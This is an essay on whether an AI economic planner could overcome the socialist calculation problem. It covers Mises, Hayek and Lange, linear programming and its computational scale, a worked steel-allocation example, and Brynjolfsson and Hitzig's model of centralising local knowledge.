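# Dissent and Local Knowledge as Information for an AI Economic Planner

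## The calculation debate and the idea of an AI planner

The socialist calculation debate is a dispute among economists, begun in 1920, over whether a central authority can sensibly decide how an economy uses its resources without markets for machines, raw materials and other means of production. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, of the Austrian school, argued that it cannot, while the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that it can. Advances in AI have revived the dispute because an AI planner (an AI system that centrally decides how a firm, a sector or a whole economy uses its resources) would work faster than a ministry of clerks.

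Even a system that could process all the data an economy produces, including every invoice and sensor reading, could still miss some relevant knowledge. A foreman may know that one press jams in damp weather but never have written it down. A plant manager may know that the plant could manage with a fifth less steel but have good reasons to keep quiet about it. And perhaps nobody knows yet whether people would buy a product that no one has tried to sell.

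*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) recasts Mises's problem as a question in formal logic. It confines its results to human planners and explicitly leaves open the possibility of an omniscient one. An AI planner would fall somewhere between the two.

### Prices for things nobody sells

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns all the means of production and hands out coupons for consumer goods. People can still trade the goods they receive, so exchange rates form between goods such as cigars and cigarettes, and money can survive in this trade. But machines, ore and railway track are never bought or sold, so they have no prices. The calculation problem is that without markets for capital goods, there are no meaningful prices for comparing methods of production.

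His example was a new railway line, which makes some transport cheaper but uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Nobody can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work, so without a common unit the authority cannot tell whether the savings exceed the costs. It can still order the line built, but it would be guessing.

Many socialists of the time proposed labour hours as the unit of calculation. Mises answered with an example of two goods, P and Q, that each take ten hours of labour in total. P needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. Q needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. P uses twice as much of the scarce material as Q, but a planner counting only labour hours would treat the two goods as equal.

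Mises conceded that planners in an unchanging economy could carry on from the last market prices. He also granted that an authority might value a machine or a material by working out what society would lose without it, though he denied that it could express such values as money prices. This second concession looks larger now than it did in 1920, because the loss from removing one unit is close to what mathematicians later called a shadow price, the gain in the plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource. Shadow prices do share a common unit, that of the objective. Whether they overcome Mises's objection depends on where the planner gets the objective and the production data.

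Lange replied in 1936. He took Mises's challenge seriously and proposed, half in jest, a statue of him in the planning ministry. Jacek Kochanowicz summarises Lange's scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Consumer goods are sold in a free market. The state owns the enterprises and tells their managers to minimise costs and to produce up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals its price. A Central Planning Board sets input prices, raising a price when demand exceeds supply and lowering it when there is a surplus.

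The board in this scheme needs to know only where there are shortages and surpluses, because each plant's manager handles the details of the plant. But the scheme depends on managers following the rule. According to Kochanowicz, Hayek objected in 1940 that the state would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations, and he asked what would motivate managers or keep them from cheating.

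### Dispersed facts and fast computers

Five years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the argument to what a planner can know. He argued that the facts a planner needs are dispersed among people and never given to a single mind, which economists now call the knowledge problem. If a planner did have all the relevant information about preferences and means, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic".

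Hayek meant everyday facts, such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a tramp steamer about to sail half empty. He gave two reasons why people could not simply send these facts to a central office. The facts change from day to day, and the office works with statistics, which it can compile only by combining items that differ in place and quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences.

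In his account, prices let people act on facts they never learn. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up and users economise without needing to know which of the two happened.

Hayek wrote in the article that society can use a person's special knowledge only if it leaves the decisions to that person, or makes them "with his active coöperation". The argument for markets rests on the first option, but an AI planner might satisfy the second by consulting people and letting them contradict it.

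Lange returned to the subject at the end of his life in *The Computer and the Market*, published posthumously in 1967. As he recalled it, his opponents in the 1930s had been Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who held that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. His proposed board was meant to reach the solution by trial and error, without writing the equations down. He admitted that he had assumed this process would settle. He thought electronic computers had made the reply to Hayek and Robbins easy, because a machine could solve the equations "in less than a second". He saw the market as a slow computing device from an earlier age, prone to swings, and each of its corrections made some people richer and others poorer.

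He did not want to abolish the market altogether. He thought some problems might be too large for any computer, and that consumer goods already had a working market, which would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He gave long-term investment to the planners, arguing that today's prices reflect today's conditions and that a large investment changes those conditions. For investment decisions, he wanted future shadow prices, computed from a stated objective and a list of constraints.

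Lange never discusses in the essay who supplies the numbers for his equations. Each equation needs numbers about what some plant can do and what some group of people wants, and a faster machine does not provide them. He comes closest to acknowledging this when he says that the market must confirm the forecasts.

### Markets that discover

Two later Austrian economists, Don Lavoie in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985) and Israel Kirzner in his work on entrepreneurs, held that competition reveals things nobody knew, as well as spreading what some people already know. On a common reading of Hayek, the facts already exist in scattered places and prices transmit them, so a good enough network of sensors and reports might do the same job. But Kirzner's entrepreneur notices a gap between what people pay and what they might pay, which nobody was searching for because nobody suspected it. Rivals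 then act on conflicting guesses, and profits and losses separate the better guesses from the worse.

The Spanish economist Jesús Huerta de Soto gives the strong version of the argument in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), which holds that without private ownership and free enterprise, the information needed for coordination never comes into being. In *AI and Economic Calculation*, on the blog Knowledge Problem, Lynne Kiesling makes a related distinction between computation, which works on data, and economic calculation, which in her sense requires people to judge what they would give up for what. Data are only an incomplete substitute for those judgements.

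The argument from discovery is strong against a planner that works only from past records, but weaker against one that experiments. A central body can run pilot plants, back two rival methods at once and offer goods for sale to see who wants them, all of which large firms do. But a single decision-maker might not pay for trials that it expects to fail, whereas in a market a stubborn investor who disagrees with everybody else can fund them. The argument does not support Huerta de Soto's stronger claim that the information cannot arise at all without private ownership.

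### Computation, knowledge and incentives

The debate mixes three objections to planning, and AI bears on each of them differently.

The computation objection is that nobody could work out the plan in time, even with all the data. Hayek and Robbins made this objection in the 1930s, if Lange reported them fairly, and both of Lange's proposals answer it. Few people still defend it. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper favorable to planning, states that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue. The same paper calls the knowledge objection "still very valid", since a planner would not know what to compute. Hayek made that argument in 1945, and Lavoie and Kirzner sharpened it.

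The incentive problem is that people who hold information or do the work may gain by misreporting or shirking. Mises devoted a section of his essay to this problem, writing that a manager without property bears only moral responsibility for losses and that each worker has more to gain from everyone else's diligence than from his own. Making every fact easy to write down would not solve the incentive problem, just as universal honesty would not solve the knowledge problem. Soviet planners constantly faced the incentive problem, and the main theoretical response to it is mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people benefit from telling the truth.

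Mises's calculation problem does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. It is a knowledge problem until someone supplies the objective and the production data. After that it is only a computation problem, and shadow prices do what Mises thought only market prices could do.

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a computational planner with two simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner won in every economy, with an average welfare loss of 0.10 against 0.27 for the better of the two markets in the main set of runs. But the program gave the planner the full table of which industries need which inputs and did not let the market's firms use it. In a typical run, about 40 per cent of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these flaws and concludes that the result does not show planning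 to be superior. The planner did well on computation, but the program assumed away most of the knowledge problem, so the result should not be read as an answer to every objection to planning.

### Who would do the planning

A state is the obvious candidate to run an AI planner. Chile tried an early version under Salvador Allende with Project Cybersyn, which aimed to collect reports from industry in near real time and flag the exceptions for people to handle. A large firm that lets an AI system allocate stock, staff and machines among its branches is also running an AI planner, on a smaller scale. So is an online platform that decides which driver gets which job.

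Successful planning inside a firm is weaker evidence for a planned economy than it may seem. Mises noticed that state enterprises could keep sensible accounts because they were an "oasis" in a market society, buying their inputs at market prices and copying improvements from private rivals. A firm's AI planner has the same advantage, but a planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to use, except perhaps those from abroad.

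Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese platform company Alibaba, has predicted that big data and AI will "allow us to finally achieve a planned economy". Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela quote him in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). In passages reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, they reply that this repeats Lange's proposal and his mistake of treating a knowledge problem as a computing problem. According to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times argued in August 2026 that AI overturns the assumptions of the old debate and makes a socialist economy possible. The economist Craig Pirrong answered him in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on the blog Streetwise Professor, with Hayek's point that the knowledge a planner needs is local and much of it tacit.

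Daron Acemoglu gave a more divided answer in Project Syndicate in 2023. He judged "AI socialism" a superficial challenge to Hayek, because Hayek cared about the creation of information as well as its use, and because the knowledge he described cannot enter into statistics. Acemoglu inferred that not even an all-powerful language model could handle such knowledge. This inference is too quick, because Hayek objected that statistics lump unlike things together, and a system that reads free text, photographs and machine logs need not do so. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have since built a formal model around that possibility.

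Acemoglu's deeper worry was that AI also centralises information inside market economies, in the hands of a few companies such as Google and Microsoft. He therefore wanted regulation to protect the decentralisation that Hayek valued.

A public dispute over handing decisions to AI began in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some staff at the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also pointed to a 2024 essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sketched one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both defended human control. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to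 say he favoured surrendering free will. Amodei also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task. Axios stood by its story. Amodei argued that people should keep self-determination even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, a possibility that Mises and Hayek would have disputed.

### What people know, and how they disagree

Local knowledge is what a person on the spot knows about the circumstances of time and place, such as that a steamer is sailing half-empty (Hayek's example) or that a press jams. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a welder's sense of when a joint will hold. Private information is any fact relevant to a decision that one party knows and the planner does not. The three overlap, but they call for different remedies. A sensor may capture a local fact, but it will capture less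 of the welder's skill, and a manager who profits from hiding spare capacity may find a way around it.

Some of this knowledge reaches a planner through how people respond to its instructions. Noncompliance means departing from the plan or recommendation for any reason, such as laziness, theft or better judgement. An override is noncompliance that the system permits, in which a person replaces the algorithm's decision with their own. Dissent is open disagreement with the plan. Noncompliance and dissent can occur separately, since a foreman might hoard steel without voicing any disagreement, or file an objection and then carry out the order.

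People can dissent about the plan's facts or about its aims. If a worker says "This press cannot run at that speed," the planner can send someone to check. The objection "We should not be building this dam" may rest on an error about river flow, but if it rests on no factual error, no measurement will settle it. Work on computing plans tends to leave out aims. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, for instance, takes the list of required outputs as given and expressly sets aside how anyone arrives at it.

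Acemoglu's example of the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which he says killed five million people, shows how much a focus on information alone can leave out. In his Project Syndicate article, he argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Stalin would have used better data for the same purpose.

Market prices also leave out some things people value, as Mises himself pointed out. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourist traffic. Mises thought this did little harm, because people who know how much they value the waterfall can weigh it directly. A distant planner doesn't know how much they value it, and may first find out when the people who live beside the waterfall object.

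## Computing a plan when the data are known

Suppose a planner already has correct figures for every factory and every want, an assumption Hayek rejected. The planner still has to add up everything a list of finished goods requires, including the inputs to the inputs, and choose among competing uses for scarce resources. Economists and mathematicians worked out methods for both jobs in the 1930s and 1940s, and computers have since made those methods fast.

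### Adding up the requirements

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output analysis, which records in a table A how much of each product goes into one unit of every other product. Let d be the list of goods that final users should receive and x the list of total outputs. Total output has to cover final deliveries plus everything that production itself uses up:

x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹d

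Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number one.

Say a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal, a tonne of coal uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel in rails and tools, and final users want 900 tonnes of steel and no coal. Making the 900 tonnes takes 450 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal takes another 90 tonnes of steel, which takes another 45 tonnes of coal, and so on. The extra amounts shrink each round, and the totals settle at 1,000 tonnes of steel and 500 of coal. The inverse matrix gives the same totals in one step. If the extra amounts grew instead, the economy would use up more than it made, and no plan could meet the demand.

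The method has one fixed recipe for each product, so it cannot compare two ways of making steel. It also takes the list d as given, so it cannot show that people would have been better off with less steel and more of something else.

### Choosing among rival uses

In 1938 the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to distribute raw materials so as to get the most output, as Econlib tells the story. Kantorovich's answer, in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939), also covered freight shipments and the use of arable land. Mathematicians now call the technique linear programming. In its standard form the problem is to

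maximise v·y subject to Cy ≤ b

where y lists how much to make by each method, v gives the value of a unit of each output, b lists the available resources, and C records how much of each resource each method takes. If a factory can make the same product in three ways, the three ways simply enter as separate columns of C.

The solution also gives every resource a shadow price, which Kantorovich called a "resolving multiplier". A resource that the plan leaves partly unused has a shadow price of zero, since more of it would add nothing.

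Shadow prices distinguish the goods P and Q in Mises's example, which each take ten hours of labour in total although P uses twice as much of a scarce material. P takes 8 hours plus 2 units of the material, Q takes 9 hours plus 1 unit, and each unit takes an hour to produce. Suppose an extra hour of labour would add 1 to the value of the plan and an extra unit of the material would add 3, because its deposit is small. Then P costs 8 + (2 × 3) = 14 and Q costs 9 + 3 = 12. The planner can calculate this difference without anyone having bought or sold the material.

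Shadow prices also make a huge plan easier to check. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, works through Kantorovich's result for an economy in which machines do all the production and management. A plan is locally optimal, meaning that no small change can improve it, if and only if some set of shadow prices makes every process in use break even and no idle process profitable. An AI planner could therefore check its plan one process at a time.

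### A hundred tonnes of steel

The rest of the argument uses a small example in which a planner has 100 tonnes of steel to divide between workshops A and B. A workshop with productivity θ gets a value of θq − q²/2 from q tonnes. The next tonne is worth θ − q, so each tonne is worth a little less than the one before.

At first A has a productivity of 80 and B has a productivity of 60. The best split makes the next tonne equally valuable in both workshops, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving some steel. Setting 80 − q for A equal to 60 − q for B, with the two amounts adding up to 100, gives 60 tonnes to A and 40 to B. The next tonne is then worth 20 in either workshop, which is the shadow price. The total value is 3,000 + 1,600 = 4,600.

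Now B finds a better way to use its steel and its productivity rises to 90, but nobody tells the planner.

| | Steel for A | Steel for B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's productivity is 60, best plan | 60 | 40 | 4,600 |
| B's productivity is 90, old plan kept | 60 | 40 | 5,800 |
| B's productivity is 90, best plan | 45 | 55 | 6,025 |

Keeping the old plan loses 225. The planner's arithmetic was correct, and rerunning the calculation on a faster machine would give 60 and 40 again. Total value rose, so a planner that tracked only the total would not detect the loss.

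In this example, an error of e in B's productivity puts e/2 tonnes in the wrong place and causes a loss of e²/4. An error of 10 loses 25, and an error of 30 loses 225. Slightly stale data therefore do much less harm than data that miss a large change. The shadow price is also wrong. It should now be 35, so a planner still using 20 would turn down extra steel offered at 30.

### How large a plan a computer can handle

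Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, dispute the view that a modern economy is too complex to plan in detail. They based their calculations on an estimate of 10 million distinct products in the Soviet economy and a mid-1980s supercomputer that ran 200 million instructions a second. Inverting Leontief's matrix by the textbook method would have taken about 1.5 million years. Going round by round, as with the coal and steel above, would have cut that to about three years. But the table is nearly all zeros, because each product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs. A program that skips the zeros would finish in 17 minutes. By comparison, the first Soviet input–output model, built in 1960, distinguished 157 products.

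They granted that earlier critics of such calculations were probably right at the time. On collecting the data, they cited another of their papers, which proposed a network of cheap personal computers with a spreadsheet for each enterprise.

Computing a plan from known data no longer requires a supercomputer. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* plans 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware, with a new plan every night, and assumes that everyone involved wants to cooperate.

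In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to readers who had cited Cockshott against him, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that Cockshott had only shown how to add up what a plan requires once somebody has the plan. Choosing what to make, and by which methods, is a different problem that requires linear programming and far more computing. The planner can't avoid this problem by telling every factory to use the most efficient technique, because unless one technique uses less of every input, which one is most efficient depends on the inputs' relative values.

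Shalizi had estimated how much more in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*. The best guarantee he knew of for a problem with n variables and m constraints, solved to within an error of ε, was a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε)

which grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. He started from 12 million Soviet products and generously assumed that a computer could plan for them in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same good in different places as different goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and one plan takes about a thousand years. Having the planner compute only prices and leave the quantities to firms would not help, since no known method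 finds the prices faster than the plan.

Fourteen years later, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a linear programme with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes. They used 76 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that also run AI models. Much of the gain comes from a change of method. Shalizi's formula describes interior-point methods, which solve a large system of equations at every step. The newer solvers descend from the one that Applegate and colleagues describe in *PDLP* (2025), and they mostly multiply the table by a list of numbers, thousands of times. On each pass the program adjusts the quantities to suit the current shadow prices, then adjusts the shadow prices according to which limits the quantities exceed. This is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do by trial and error, except that the shortages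 occur in the calculation instead of in the economy.

So the thousand-year estimate no longer holds for a problem of that size. A real economy may be harder to plan, though, because the record problem was artificial and much more regular, with 34 commodities moving from factories through warehouses to five stores. Some smaller problems were harder to solve. Deza and colleagues took eight hours to solve one with 32 million variables, about locating sources of heat, and did not solve a harder version with the same number of variables. Adding processors does not always help. On a shipping problem, four GPUs took slightly longer than one to do the same number of passes, because they spent so much time exchanging results. Shalizi had warned that splitting up the work helps only when the problem has a suitable structure.

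He also thought that a thousand locations was a very conservative figure. With a million locations, the plan would have about 12 trillion variables, roughly 900 times the record.

### Fixed costs

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth nappy takes the same resources as the first. Convex programming, a related method that computers also handle well, allows each extra unit to take more resources than the last, which covers the steel example. But many inputs are needed in lumps. In Shalizi's example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few people are on board. Such problems are "nonconvex", and he pointed out that no general-purpose method solves them quickly.

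Suppose workshop B, with its original productivity of 60, has to light a furnace at a cost of 1,000 before it can use any steel. Running both workshops is still best, since it yields 4,600 − 1,000 = 3,600, while A alone can get at most 3,200. But at the old shadow price of 20, B gains only 800 from its 40 tonnes after paying for the steel, which is less than the cost of the furnace, so it would rather close. If the price falls far enough for B to open, the two workshops together ask for more than the 100 tonnes available, so no price makes their demand equal the supply.

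The planner has to compare the plan with the furnace lit to the plan with it cold. That is easy for one furnace, but fifty furnaces allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Good software can rule out most of them without trying them, but this is not guaranteed.

Faster linear programming helps indirectly with all-or-nothing decisions. One of the test problems that Deza and colleagues solved concerns the routes of the world's container ships. They solved a relaxed version, which lets all-or-nothing decisions take fractional values, so its answer may call for half a ship. No workable plan can do better than the relaxed one, so the planner can use it to judge how good a workable plan is. The standard proofs that markets are efficient also fail when there are fixed costs, as Shalizi noted, so fixed costs are not a point in favour of markets.

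### Is there a barrier in principle?

A mathematical proof that no computer can plan an economy would make these comparisons of speed pointless. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) plan to prove a similar result in future work. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, they put Mises's theory of human action into formal logic and derive results such as the existence of opportunity cost and diminishing marginal utility. Their system does not yet include production, ownership, exchange or money, so it cannot yet express the calculation problem. The planned theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every economy the completed system could describe, whether some allocation reaches a given target.

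Even if the theorem were proved, it would be only a limited objection to an AI planner. It would concern a single method that has to work for every describable economy, including economies built to imitate arbitrary computer programs. A planner deals with only one economy, and if its plan is a finite linear programme, known methods can always determine whether the target is achievable.

### Choosing the objective

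Every calculation so far began with values for the outputs. In the steel example, the planner counts a unit of value from A the same as a unit from B. If the planner gives B's output one and a half times the weight of A's, perhaps because B makes ambulances, the best split changes from 60 for A and 40 for B to 56 and 44. The planner can't derive these weights from facts about steel.

Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions of the output, say three nappies to every towel, and maximising the number of such sets. Shalizi replied that somebody then has to choose the proportions. No official could form a real preference about each of 12 million goods in a thousand places. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but whoever filled in the details would make further choices about what matters.

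Current computing helps with the large number of weights. A system with data on what people buy can forecast demand for many goods, and *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* proposes doing this for habits that change slowly. Computing helps less with disagreement, because a forecast of what each person wants does not settle whose wants should come first.

McAllester lets consumers set the weights. The machines run production, people buy what they like, and the plan maximises output weighted by the prices people pay. He concedes that this gives rich people more influence, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if all consumers had the same basic income. He also points out that a good nobody has offered for sale has no consumer price, so his model sets its price at zero. A plan can then pass the test for being optimal while missing a product that people would have paid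 well for, which is the kind of product Kirzner's entrepreneur looks for.

### A simulation that gives the planner the answers

Fernández Salguero's planner beat two simulated markets, but the benchmark supplied much of the information a real planner would have to find out. Performance was measured by a loss that combines eleven failings, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution. The ordinary market's mean loss was 0.3072, about three times the planner's. The other market, a "meta-market" with more hedging and smoother prices, did better than the ordinary one.

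The planner sees demand with an error of about 3 per cent, solves Leontief's equation, and then tops up essential sectors towards 94 per cent of what people need. In the markets, 140 firms land at random in 150 sectors and adjust to changing prices for ten rounds. Fernández Salguero lists several features of this set-up that favour the planner:

- No firm could move into the sectors that started without one. With random placement, about 59 empty sectors are to be expected.
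- Besides lacking the planner's table of inputs, the firms did not buy inputs from one another at all.
- The program corrected the planner's demand figures with hidden regional information, the very kind of knowledge that Hayek thought a centre could not collect.
- It fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner did.
- It compared the planner's total output with final demand, although other industries would use up part of that output.

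The planner also did better in each of 100 further economies. The same program generated all of them, so they shared the same bias, and testing more would add no evidence. In a simulated fuel crisis, 8 per cent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78 per cent under the ordinary market. But the planner had a rule for protecting essential goods and the market did not, so the gap may be due more to that rule than to planning.

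The steel example could produce the same kind of result, because the outcome depends mostly on who is given B's new productivity figure. If a programmer tells the planner that the figure is now 90 and leaves the traders in a simulated market to find out by trial, the planner scores 6,025 and the market probably scores less. If the planner keeps the old figure of 60, it scores 5,800, and a market could beat it because B would pay up to 50 for another tonne that is worth only 20 to A.

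Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test, in which households know their own needs, firms know their own methods and stocks, and the planner has only reports, audits and totals that arrive late.

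## Moving local knowledge to the centre

In the steel example, the planner loses 225 because nobody tells it that workshop B has found a better method. An AI system with access to B's machine logs might have detected the improvement anyway. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect that if AI could do this in general, control over assets would shift from people on the spot to a central office, certainly in firms and perhaps in whole economies.

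Hayek wanted the people who have the knowledge to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge and decisions belong together, but point out that decisions could be made at the centre if the knowledge were moved there.

### Two cafés and a head office

A hypothetical café chain has a head office and two managers, who each run one café. Either the head office owns all the ovens, or each manager owns the ones in her café. Once the three have settled who owns what, each puts effort into something no contract can specify in advance. A manager might master the neighbourhood's favourite cuisine. Then they produce and divide the proceeds.

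Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A manager can produce something before anyone else joins only if she owns her ovens. The two managers cannot work together without the head office. Everybody bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the return, so everybody does too little. The better form of ownership is therefore the one that gives people more reason to make an effort.

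The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when she and the head office can use both cafés' ovens instead of only hers. The local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the return on her effort that she could get from her own café without the head office. Let V be what a little extra effort adds when all three work together, and v what it adds when she and the head office have only her café. Her reward for the extra effort is then

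V/3 + λv/6 if the head office owns both cafés' ovens

V/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own

The term αv/2 is her fallback, which reflects what she could earn alone with her ovens. It counts for a half because she joins before the head office in half of the possible orders. Central ownership gives her the larger reward when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α

The head office always has more reason to invest when it owns everything. So if λ passes this threshold, everybody tries harder under central ownership and the total surplus is larger (Proposition 1). With α = 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so access to both cafés has to make a manager's effort 60 per cent more productive. With α = 0, any gain from coordination is enough.

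The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If α is 0.2 and λ is only 1.4, the managers do less under central ownership while the head office does more, and the total could rise or fall.

### When only the manager knows

To represent Hayek's objection, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a second asset to each café, the manager's local knowledge, and assume that the ovens are worthless without it. Suppose only the manager can hold this knowledge. If the head office owns all the ovens but works with only one manager, the other café's ovens stand idle. The manager's term λv/6 then shrinks to v/6, so she loses her fallback and gains nothing in return. The head office has the same incentive to invest as it would if the managers owned the ovens. It follows that when local knowledge cannot be transferred, the surplus is higher if the managers own the ovens (Proposition 2).

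If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the ovens and the knowledge can move together, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. This removes a previously decisive argument for local ownership, but it does not by itself favour the centre. The result depends on how much the cafés gain from coordination and how well each could do alone.

A head office that can obtain all the knowledge may still be unable to use it in time. Let there be N managers, and let K̄ be the number of cafés whose affairs the head office can process. Proposition 3 says that if the managers are all alike, central ownership gives a larger surplus whenever

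λ > (N/K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With α = 0.2 and 100 cafés, a head office needs a λ of about 12 if it can process only 10 of the cafés, about 2.41 if it can process 50, and about 1.2 if it can process all of them. AI raises K̄, because a model can take in far more material at once than a person can, and can search even larger stores of it. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a chain that doesn't meet it might still do better under central ownership.

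Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any firm or country. They also assume that λ is the same whether the head office coordinates two cafés or a hundred, which they admit is a strong assumption. In their model, the parties always end up working together whoever owns the ovens, so ownership matters only through its effect on effort. The model does not include mistakes in allocation, such as sending flour to the wrong café, so it has no equivalent of the 225 that the steel planner loses through ignorance. It also does not include managers who pass on false figures.

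### Cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their prediction with examples from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to forecast customer traffic and decide when each shop should mix dough, what it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking all its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central buyers decided what each store would stock and how much.

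Small retailers lost market share over the same decades. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses fell from about half of US retail sales and employment to about a third. The four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent now.

The two companies show that a head office can plan for many shops in detail, even with software far weaker than today's. But both bought their supplies at market prices, like the state enterprises that Mises described. A chain that stocks the wrong things also loses shoppers to its rivals, while a planner for the whole economy would have no rivals and could go on making the same mistake for longer.

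The market share figures are weaker evidence because they record which firm makes the sale but not who in the firm makes the decisions. A very large chain might leave many decisions to its store managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that the trends fit their account, and warn that the past may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

### Knowledge can also move outwards

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote the published comment on their work. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of the tacit knowledge in a franchise is held at headquarters by the people who understand marketing and supply chains. Many of the local decisions are already in the franchise manual. If AI can extract skill from people and pass it on, it can give a café owner the forecasting and stock control that she used to need a franchiser for.

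In the café model, this would raise α. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 2.8, and a chain that had good reason to centralise may no longer have one.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that knowledge could flow this way, but still expect centralisation wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. In the slides for their paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) add that single AI agents have been outperforming complicated teams of them. That finding is about how to arrange software, and it has little bearing on whether a café owner with a good AI system still needs a franchiser.

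Goldfarb's other examples are Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which provide payments, logistics and analytics to millions of small sellers who decide for themselves what to sell. They suggest that coordination doesn't always need central ownership. He acknowledges that his case depends on wide access to AI, and is stronger if several competing models remain available than if one company controls the best one. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm. He notes that, by the same logic, his own argument would predict a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism.

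### What AI can learn from records and behaviour

All of this assumes that AI can turn local knowledge into something transferable. How far it can do this depends on the kind of knowledge. Some is already in records, some shows only in how people act, some concerns rare or one-off circumstances, and some doesn't exist until somebody tries something.

Local knowledge is easiest to move to the centre when it is already recorded. Two of Hayek's examples, the half-empty steamer and the surplus stock, are now usually entries in a booking system or an inventory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's detailed sales data can outdo a shopkeeper's knowledge of which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream.

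Skill that people can't put into words looks much harder to move to the centre. Boettke, Candela and Truitt's *The Socialist Calculation Debate* bases its case against AI planning on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. A good swimmer can describe only loosely what each part of the body does, and they argue that noticing a business problem is a similar skill. A planner has only explicit knowledge to work with, so it has less than markets, which also use knowledge that nobody can make explicit.

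But AI does not need the knowledge to be explicit. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) describes a company that trained an assistant on the conversations of its successful customer-support workers and gave it to more than 5,000 staff. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. The experts did not have to explain their methods, because the system learned from examples, much as an apprentice would. Polanyi thought no amount of theory could teach someone to drive, yet some cars now drive themselves. DBx wrote on the blog Cafe Hayek in July 2026 that AI is no more able to replace markets than an abacus is. That may be true, but AI, unlike an abacus, can learn skills from examples of people's work.

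The customer-support result also fits Goldfarb's account at least as well as it fits a planner's. The company's system passed skills from the best workers to the novices, who still dealt with the customers themselves.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay written partly against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, concedes the point about driving but argues that social judgement is different in kind. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She takes in his posture and the rhythm of his speech as one impression, and according to the essay, no increase in processing power would let a machine do the same. This is an assertion that a bank could test by checking whether a system trained on recordings of such meetings predicts which loans go bad.

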